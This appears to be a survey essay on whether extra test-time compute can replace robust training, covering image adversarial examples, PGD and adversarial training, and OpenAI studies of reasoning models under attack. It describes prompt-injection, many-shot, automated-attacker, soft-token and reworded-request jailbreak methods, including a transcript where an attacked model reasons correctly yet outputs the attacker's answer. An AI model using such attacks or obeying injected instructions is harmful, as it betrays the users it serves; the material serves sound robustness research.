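# Can More Test-Time Compute Replace Better Design in Defending Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples?

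## Adversarial examples and the places where computation can be spent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and other researchers have broken most of them. Researchers are also still studying the basic phenomenon, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

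The usual defences change the model's training or architecture before it is used. Others leave the model unchanged and use more computation on each input, for instance by letting the system reason for longer or by cleaning the input first. People disagree about whether this extra computation can replace a better-designed model. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms, so the definitions come first.

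### A panda and a gibbon

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used GoogLeNet, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of a large collection called ImageNet. The network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats these figures as the typical illustration. The pattern changed each pixel's three colour values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. People cannot tell the two pictures apart. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), observers find no meaningful structure in the pattern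 even when it is magnified enough to be visible.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. The attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, and the score shifts by

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n, \qquad \eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

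No value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift in the score grows with the number of values. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and weights of size 0.01 (an invented figure, for scale), the score moves by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers, to make training easier, keep them close enough to linear for the small changes to add up.

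An adversarial example for a natural input $x$ with true label $y$ is a changed input $x'$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and that the model labels as something other than $y$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. In image work, the distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one colour value. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 or 8.

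The limit on the size of a change is a restriction placed on the attacker, not part of the definition of an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a small change should leave the true class as it was, so any change in the model's answer is an error. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can move every value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify. Real attackers need not respect an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but Carlini and colleagues defend the restriction, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic rules.

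### The attacker's search

Training gives a network weights $\theta$ that keep a loss $L$ low, where the loss is a number that rises as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker holds the weights fixed and pushes the loss up by changing the input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so attackers search for an approximate solution. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is kept for historical reasons, but the attacker increases the loss. PGD works as follows.

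1. Pick a random starting point inside the budget around $x$.
2. Run the network on that point and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
5. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. This is the projection.
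6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end check whether the network's label has changed.

In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ is the projection. Take a pixel whose red value is 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The value may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, and there it stays. Meanwhile every other value in the picture is making its own moves.

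The panda image was made with a cruder method, a single step of full size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this method as designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation. Many small steps do better because the gradient changes as the input moves, and the attacker can adjust the direction after each step.

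How close PGD comes to the true maximum is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, though they grant that isolated higher peaks could exist. They tested static networks, whose weights and procedure stay fixed and which make one pass over each input. When a defender adds further computation to such a network, the attacker faces a different function, and the conjecture needs testing again.

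### What the attacker knows

PGD uses the model's gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. An attack with full access to the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be its confidence in each class or just the final label, and has to search by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need the target's gradient, but computes an adversarial example on another model and sends it to the target. This often works because different networks tend to err on the same inputs. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards body, also treats white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

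Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They borrow the principle from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret. A defence may use fresh, secret random numbers for each input, but it may not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the method. They therefore call for an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence. An off-the-shelf attack is a poor substitute because it was tuned against older defences.

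### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on natural inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst input within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

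The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The trainer has to rerun the attack for every batch because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This requires roughly eight forward-and-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

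The resulting network is still static and takes no more compute to run at test time than an ordinary network of the same size. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) object in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that the trainer must spend compute generating the attacks and know in advance what sort of change the attacker will make.

### Why a measured robustness is only an upper bound

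Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images and the attack fails on 60. The 40 successes show that adversarial examples exist for those images, so the model is robust on at most 60. It may be robust on fewer, because a failed attack can mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the search missed one. If a different attack then breaks 8 of the remaining images, the upper bound falls to 52, even though the model has not changed.

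The rows below show how much the figure can change for a single network. All of them use the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Model on which the attacker computed the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on natural images only | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
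| One gradient-sign step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who had stopped at the 86.0% figure would have called the network nearly immune. A weaker attack can raise this kind of upper bound without any improvement in the model. A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and for most networks such proofs are infeasible or cover only very small budgets.

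Gradient masking is a common cause of bad bounds. It occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist. The gradient attack then fails and the measured robust accuracy goes up, even though the adversarial examples are still there.

### Three budgets

Besides $\epsilon$, which limits the size of the change, we need to distinguish three amounts of computation. The developer uses training compute once, before deployment. The defender uses test-time compute (often called inference-time compute) on every input, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with. The attacker uses attack compute to find each adversarial example.

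Test-time compute takes several forms:

- A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text, its reasoning tokens, before it answers, and the defender can ask for a longer chain.
- A defence can run an optimisation for each input, taking gradient steps that adjust the input or the network's internal activations until some auxiliary measure looks normal.
- Purification alters the input before classification in order to remove an adversarial perturbation, often with a generative model that has learned what natural images look like.
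- Averaging over noisy copies means adding random noise to the input many times, classifying each copy and combining the answers.

One defence can use several of these at once, and the amount of extra computation varies widely. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) timed nine adaptive test-time defences for image classifiers and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long per input as the underlying static model.

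Increasing a defence's test-time compute also increases the compute needed to attack it, because each step of a white-box attack has to run the defence. If each classification takes a hundred times more compute, a twenty-step attack takes roughly a hundred times more too. An evaluator with fixed hardware will then run a weaker attack and record a higher robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that if two defences are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to break and the other takes one, the extra time does not increase robustness. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to imagine an attacker who will take as long as the best attack requires. Zaremba and colleagues instead measure the attacker's success as a function of both test-time compute and attack effort, which they count in prompt length, number of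 attempts or optimisation steps. Their results show how much effort the tested attacks need to succeed, but do not establish what would happen outside the tested range or under other kinds of attack.

### Three claims

The claim that more computation makes models robust can mean at least two things, and denying it is a third position. Let $R(M, c)$ be the accuracy that model $M$ keeps under the best attack within the budget when the defender uses extra computation $c$ on each input. A static model has $c = 0$.

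The substitution claim is that a non-robust model with enough test-time compute matches a robust one: $R(\text{non-robust}, c) \ge R(\text{robust}, 0)$ for some $c$ that is practical for a defender. Supporting it would require taking a model with no adversarial training, adding the computation, attacking the whole system adaptively, and showing that it is at least as robust as an adversarially trained static model on the same data at the same $\epsilon$. Croce and colleagues re-examined a purification defence, built on a non-robust network, whose designers had reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under a stronger attack, its robust accuracy fell to 33.7%, and it used 176 times as much computation at inference. The network alone had 0% robust accuracy, so the added computation may well have helped, but a robust static network in the same study reached 63.0% without any.

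The complement claim is that test-time compute makes an already robust model more robust: $R(\text{robust}, c) > R(\text{robust}, 0)$. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, defend a stronger version, in which the gain from test-time compute grows with base robustness, the underlying model's robust accuracy without a test-time defence. Testing the plain version requires comparing one robust model with and without the computation, each against the best attack anyone can devise for it. Croce and colleagues studied a purifier added to an adversarially trained network that had 49.3% robust accuracy by itself. Against adversarial examples transferred from the bare network, the purified system had 56.0% robust accuracy, an apparent gain. When they attacked the purified system directly, its robust accuracy was 43.8%, lower than the network's without the purifier.

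In both comparisons, the experimenter can measure only an upper bound on $R$ for each system, not $R$ itself. The bound is usually looser for the system that uses more computation, because that system is harder to attack well, so the bounds can differ even when $R$ does not. Sampling error also matters. With 1,000 test images, it is about one and a half points for a figure near 60%, so a one-point gain means little without more images or an image-by-image comparison.

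The third position is that test-time compute has no reliable effect, so it neither replaces better design nor complements it. Its supporters can accept that some defences help a little. They predict that reported gains will shrink as attackers adapt, leaving the defended model about as robust as the underlying static model, and sometimes less. One broken defence is weak evidence for this, since the next might hold, but a long run of broken defences is stronger evidence. The evidence against it would be a gain of several points over the same static model that persisted while independent attackers with full access to the defence kept increasing their effort and changing their methods.

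## The view that a model becomes harder to fool when it reasons for longer

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI argued that language models become more robust simply by reasoning for longer. They began with the failure to secure image classifiers, which had outperformed people on ImageNet for nearly a decade but could still be fooled by changes too small to see. They quoted Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the evaluation guidelines described above, as saying that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

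Training larger models had not helped much either. Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* (2024) that language models trained with more compute tended to do worse on jailbreak tests, in which an attacker writes a prompt meant to make the model break its own rules. Howe and colleagues found in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024) that larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably.

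Adversarial training works, and Zaremba and colleagues grant that it has the best results. Their main objection is that the trainer must know the attacker's options in advance. That is easy for images with a budget of 8/255. It is much harder for text, where the options are all the messages that ought to leave the model's answer unchanged, and nobody can list those or search through them efficiently. So developers train against the attacks they know, attackers find others, and the developers train again.

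Longer reasoning avoids this objection because it isn't tailored to a particular attack and needs no information about what the attacker will do. Developers already use it to make models better at mathematics and programming. It also improves answers to ordinary inputs, whereas adversarial training often makes them somewhat worse. Zaremba and colleagues suggest in their summary for OpenAI's website that longer reasoning might therefore help even against unforeseen attacks, though they call their evidence preliminary.

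The claim that the models received no adversarial training applies only to the tasks and attacks in the study. The models had already gone through OpenAI's safety training, and some of the experiments depend on rules they learned there.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers asked o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024, for different amounts of reasoning. They attacked the models at each level and sampled many answers to estimate how often the attacker got the intended answer. In most experiments they also varied the attacker's effort, which gave a grid of success rates $p(a, c)$, where $a$ is the attacker's effort and $c$ is the computation the model uses for reasoning.

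In the simplest tasks, the model had to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, or solve a harder problem from a collection called MATH. An instruction at the top of the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags. The attacker could write anything between the tags except the closing tag, and could change nothing else. This restricts where the attacker writes, rather than using a budget $\epsilon$ to limit how far the input moves.

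The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For 66 × 53, which equals 3,498, those targets would be 42, 3,499 and 24,486. The researchers deliberately made the task artificial so that anyone could check whether an attack had worked, whereas people can disagree about whether a reply breaks a policy on harmful content.

They attacked the arithmetic tasks in three main ways:

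- A many-shot attack fills the block with solved examples whose answers all follow the attacker's pattern. The attacker's effort is the length of the block.
- An automated attacker, itself a language model, writes a message, gets a description of how the target responded, and tries again, up to 25 times.
- A soft-token attack requires the model's weights. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attacker skips the text and uses gradients to choose the numbers directly.

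### Results where the rule is clear

Longer blocks made the many-shot attack succeed more often, but at every block length the researchers tried, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The automated attacker's success rate on arithmetic also fell. A transcript from one many-shot attack shows how reasoning can help. The model identified that the examples in the block all ended in 42 and initially treated 42 as a possible answer. It then recognised that the examples were inside the tags, ignored them and worked out 66 × 53.

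The finding is that for each fixed $a$, $p(a,c)$ approaches zero as $c$ grows. A defender would prefer a level of reasoning $c$ that holds up against every $a$, but the finding doesn't imply that one exists. An attacker who learns how long the model reasons can respond by writing a longer block. Zaremba and colleagues don't claim to have found such a level. They write that they know these models can be broken, and that their claim is about the direction in which extra reasoning moves the odds.

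The grids for the automated attacker call for extra caution because their horizontal axis shows the model's computation over a whole run, which ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. If that figure is a total, it rises with each failed attempt, so some of the downward slope would come from how the researchers counted computation. The many-shot results don't have this problem.

The web-page task is closer to how people use these models. It tests prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. Willison (2025) singled out prompt injection as the security problem to which the research might apply. Zaremba and colleagues took factual questions that a model finds hard without looking anything up, supplied a web page containing the answer, and inserted instructions in the page to output a fixed word. With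 more reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. They also tried a longer browsing session with the injected text in the last result. The success rate again approached zero once reasoning passed a certain length, and raising the number of injected instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference.

That last result may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the model. The inserted text only asked for the fixed word and left the rest of the page unchanged. A capable attacker could write something that fits the page and the user's question, and the researchers list stronger injections as future work. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in open-source models smaller than OpenAI's, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could access the reasoning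 itself.

### Human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also hired forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The attackers tried to get replies that broke OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The levels came in random order, and the attackers didn't know which one they faced. At each level they kept going until they had 20 prompts that worked. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

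| Level of reasoning | Success of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

This is the most realistic evidence in the study, because skilled people adapted to the model as they went. The longest reasoning roughly doubled their work, cutting the chance that a single attempt succeeded from about 9% to about 4%. They still found their 20 working prompts at every level of reasoning.

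The samples are also small. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the average number of attempts per success, measured over 20 successes, has a standard error of roughly 2 at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The difference between those two levels is probably real, but the middle three levels show no trend.

The transfer figures have a different weakness. The prompts used at the lowest level had beaten models that reasoned for longer, while those used at the highest level had beaten models that reasoned for less time. If beating a model that reasons for longer takes a better prompt, the lowest level received the stronger attacks, which could explain some of the fall from 36% to 19%. Testing all five levels on the same prompts would have removed this doubt.

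### Where longer reasoning did not help

The researchers combined each of 60 forbidden requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks. They scored each request by the worst tenth of the replies, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks would work best. On this measure, robustness rose almost steadily as the models reasoned for longer. However, longer reasoning did not protect the models when the rule they had to follow left room for argument.

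Then they gave the forbidden requests to the automated attacker and put no limits on what it could write. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed any sign of harmful intent and asked for general information on the same subject. The model supplied the information, and the grader, which compared the reply with the original request, counted this as a successful attack.

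Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to the grader. OpenAI's policy permits a reply to the reworded request, so the model had followed its rules and had nothing to correct by reasoning for longer. This is a fair explanation of why reasoning didn't help, but it is less reassuring for a defender, because the attacker may still get useful information and many real policies depend on the asker's purpose in the same way.

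The researchers may also have sorted tasks into clear and ambiguous ones after seeing the results. When they put the forbidden requests into the past tense, a many-shot attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, and longer reasoning brought no apparent improvement. After looking more closely at the replies, they concluded that the task was ambiguous. They partly checked this explanation with a test based on one of OpenAI's rules for its models, which they chose because violations are clear. The attacker was equally free to write anything, and the researchers report that longer reasoning helped. Ambiguity is therefore a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by varying only the clarity of the rule within a single task.

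In some arithmetic experiments, the attack succeeded more often when the model reasoned a little longer, then less often when it reasoned much longer. To answer with seven times the correct result, a model has to solve the problem, identify the pattern in the block and apply it. A model that barely reasons can't do this, so the attack fails. With somewhat more reasoning, the model can do what the attacker asks, and with still more, it recognises that it shouldn't. A defender who raises the reasoning level only slightly could therefore make the attack more likely to succeed.

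The soft-token attacks were the hardest to resist. When the size of the embeddings was not limited, the attacker succeeded almost every time after adding only a few of them. The optimised embeddings grew to more than a thousand times the size of ordinary ones, far outside what text could produce. When the researchers held them to normal size, longer reasoning helped more clearly, but attacks that added enough embeddings still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested. The researchers were also less sure that they had found the strongest attack in that case, because the size limit makes the optimisation harder.

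In one transcript from the unlimited attack, the model solved a problem correctly, getting 259. It checked the instructions, noted that it should ignore the text between the tags, and repeated that the answer was 259, but then answered 42. The attacker had optimised for a normal chain of reasoning followed by the wrong answer. This is a problem for the whole approach, because better reasoning can protect a model only if the final answer depends on the reasoning, and here the attacker had broken that link. Doing so required access to the model's weights, which OpenAI's customers don't have.

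### Two readings of the image results

The images most closely resemble the adversarial examples in the previous section. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, their name for a version of o1 that accepts images, on the Attack-Bard dataset. Other researchers had built this dataset in 2023 by altering photographs, within a budget of 16/255, to mislead Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They computed the changes on substitute models, so this is a transfer attack. Nobody adapted the attack to o1-v, and the attacker's effort stayed fixed throughout.

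Zaremba and colleagues report that more computation "consistently improves" robustness on these images. McDonald and colleagues find that, in the same data, the attack's success rate falls from 46% to 39% and then levels off (in the text experiments, it approached zero). They attribute the plateau to the model's low base robustness.

The two accounts are compatible, since one describes the direction of the change and the other its size. But the size matters for the claim that computation can replace a robust model. Attack-Bard has 200 images, so seven points is about 14 of them. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, even if the model would also have mislabelled the untouched photograph. Accuracy on the untouched photographs also rose with more reasoning, so some of those 14 images may reflect better recognition in general rather than greater resistance to the perturbation.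 Showing greater resistance would require the gap between clean and attacked accuracy to shrink as reasoning grows, and neither team reports that it does.

The image tests also had help that most of the text tests lacked. Zaremba and colleagues write that they used special prompts to direct the model's reasoning towards robustness only in the image experiments. Even with these prompts, old images made for another company's model fooled o1-v nearly four times in ten. An attacker working directly against o1-v could only do better. McDonald and colleagues' reading is therefore more informative on images.

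### The four conditions

Zaremba and colleagues list four things that a model needs if it is to respond safely under attack:

1. It must be able to divide its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and one person's instructions from another's.
2. There must be a specification, meaning a set of rules that settles what the model may do and which instruction wins in a conflict.
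3. The model must know those rules, either because they are in the prompt or because it learned them in training.
4. It must be able to apply the rules to the case in front of it, including a strange case that an attacker has built to be unlike anything in its training.

They claim only that longer reasoning helps with the fourth. They compare the setup to a court, where judges apply the laws that legislators write. In this comparison, the experiments test whether a judge with more time reaches better decisions when the law is clear.

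The arithmetic task shows why the claim extends no further. Its prompts meet the first condition because tags separate the attacker's text from the user's problem. They meet the second and third because the instruction to ignore the tagged block is a complete, unambiguous rule that the model can read in the prompt. The model only has to apply a known rule to an unfamiliar message, and more reasoning visibly helps with that. Because every arithmetic prompt met the first three conditions, those experiments could not show whether reasoning would make up for a missing one.

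Several of the failures look like cases where one of these conditions was missing. The reworded harmful requests did not meet the second, because the policy did not forbid the answer. Images raise a problem with the first, because no tag surrounds an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation is spread over the same pixels as the photograph, and a model can't set it aside without first telling the two apart. Zaremba and colleagues don't make this argument about images, but it follows naturally from their list and would explain why o1-v gained so little.

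The study found that when a given reasoning model had a clear rule to follow, more reasoning lowered the success of most of the attacks tried. This is a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest. Zaremba and colleagues did not compare such a model with one trained to be robust on the same task, so they did not test whether more test-time compute can replace better design.

### Later models from the same laboratory

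OpenAI has since released much stronger reasoning models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the general claim that reasoning helps models resist attempts to get round their safety rules. It also reports how well models resist known prompt injections that reach them through search and function calls. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423 out of 1, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.697, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, 0.910. In a separate test with attackers who adapt over a conversation, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

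We can't tell from these scores whether longer reasoning caused the improvement, because each model has only one score on the injection test and successive models differ in their training as well as in how they reason. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting because most users get that setting. This is a sensible way to measure everyday safety, but it doesn't test the effect of longer reasoning. Answering the 2025 question would require running new attacks on one current model at several reasoning levels.

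OpenAI gives much of the credit to training. It built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again, and it uses GPT-Red's attacks when training its production models. OpenAI says Sol had one-sixth as many failures on direct prompt injection as GPT-5.5, a model four months older (The Hacker News, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% when the instructions arrived in emails, web pages or other outside material. OpenAI had trained Sol against GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

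Another OpenAI group, which includes several of the 2025 study's researchers, took up the conditions that study had left aside. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by the developer's messages, the user's, and then whatever a tool returns. During training, an attacker model wrote conflicting messages and tested them against the current version of the target, much as PGD supplies the perturbed images in adversarial training. A short program checked whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

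Adversarial training raised GPT-5-Mini's robustness from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. It also improved robustness to kinds of attack that were not used in training. This weakens the objection that adversarial training protects only against attacks known beforehand, at least for conflicts between instructions. The results slightly support the other objection, that such training makes models worse at ordinary work. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate against o1 in comparisons of everyday answers fell from 71% to 66%.

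## The view that robustness comes from training and design

OpenAI made GPT-5-Mini more robust by training it on attacks. Researchers in image classification have been refining that kind of training since 2017, and they have consistently measured the results on CIFAR-10 photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. People who think robustness comes from training and design rely mainly on these results. They also cite the attacks by Croce and colleagues on nine defences that use extra computation at test time.

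### The record of adversarial training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. It relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks that need no manual tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a version of the leaderboard from about the end of 2020, gives 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. They had measured 45.8% themselves with twenty steps of PGD, so about three years of better attacks lowered the figure by less than two points, and few other defences from that period have lost so little.

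Other researchers then improved on the network. A 2024 network ranks first, with 73.71%, in the copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, which dates from 2025 at the latest. The table lists some of the steps in between.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 53.08% | A different loss, called TRADES |
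| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra photographs without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Extra photographs and a larger network |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Synthetic photographs from a better image generator |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A redesigned architecture |
| 2024 | 73.71% | More synthetic photographs and a better-chosen network size |

The TRADES loss shows what a change of design can mean here. The original method trains only on perturbed images. TRADES trains on the natural image and adds a penalty if the network's output changes when the attacker perturbs it:

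$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and $\beta$ controls the tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

Training-time defences can fail too. Four published ones on the 2020 leaderboard have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although each network correctly labels about nine in ten unaltered photographs. An ordinary, undefended network also scores 0.00%. So the record supports adversarial training and its descendants, but not every defence built into a network before deployment.

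### Why a bigger training run is not enough

Several of these steps used larger networks or more data, which take more computation. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could keep improving robustness just by adding training compute. They trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. The networks ranged from 36 million to 266 million weights. They also varied the loss, the number of attack steps per training image and the length of training, and they trained with and without a million synthetic images.

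They then took the best robust accuracy at each level of training compute and fitted a curve,

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha},$$

where FLOPs counts the arithmetic operations used in training. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was 0.01. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by $2^{0.01}$, or about 1.007, which would take a network from 60% to 60.4%. A hundred times as much compute would take it to about 63%. Carbon emissions and electricity costs, meanwhile, grew almost in proportion to the compute.

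To find out which choices mattered, Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a second model that predicted a classifier's robust accuracy from its training recipe. It predicted unseen recipes well. The most useful inputs were the use of synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of weights in the network. Results varied a lot with the loss, and with whether the trainer averaged the weights over time, when the recipe had no synthetic data. Adding synthetic data made those choices matter less and the size of the network matter more. They present this ranking as a hypothesis, and a choice that helps predict robustness may not cause it.

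Their curve depends on the recipes they tried, and a better recipe can beat it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed training budget between a larger network and more images. They modelled the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. (The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are new constants, unrelated to those above.) A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. They let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by a score called FID that falls to zero as generated images become statistically like real ones. To fit the constants, they trained eight sizes of network on images from seven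 generators of very different quality.

With good synthetic images, the best plan was to increase the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, the 2023 network with 70.69% robust accuracy was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% and needs less than a third of the computation for each classification. They then used more compute to train a bigger network on 500 million images, which set the 73.71% record.

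They also calculated that a network half the ideal size would need only about 10% more training compute to reach the same expected loss. A developer can therefore use more compute once, during training, to use less on every later input. Zaremba and colleagues recommend the opposite trade-off for reasoning models.

Still, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. Their record run used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs, so the estimate extrapolates to roughly a billion times more compute than they used to train any model. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for a bigger run to be a practical solution.

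To find out why the predicted ceiling was 90% and not 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled the record network. The team classed 727 of them as invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In some, the object had become unrecognisable, while in others the attack had made the image look like something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

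The match is suggestive, but three researchers are a small sample and may have been unusually familiar with such images. Their result also depends on the network under attack, because perturbations that fool a very robust network tend to change what people see too. Still, it undermines the benchmark's assumption that a small change leaves an image's true class intact, which Carlini and colleagues used to justify small perturbation budgets. At 8/255 on images this small, that assumption is sometimes false. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

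Training compute alone is a poor defence against adversarial examples, and people who favour design usually agree. The useful changes were to the loss, the data, the architecture and how developers divided their budget. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better training algorithms and image generators to help further, but they don't expect either to solve the problem completely.

### Nine defences that compute more at test time

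RobustBench's maintainers exclude most test-time defences, so we can't use the benchmark to judge whether static models beat them. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, they accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, behave the same way every time and run no optimisation loop. Their reason is that other defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

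Croce and colleagues made the missing comparison by attacking each of nine defences with methods suited to it. Seven purify the input. The other two use model adaptation, which leaves the image unchanged and alters the network's weights or internal activations while the network processes it.

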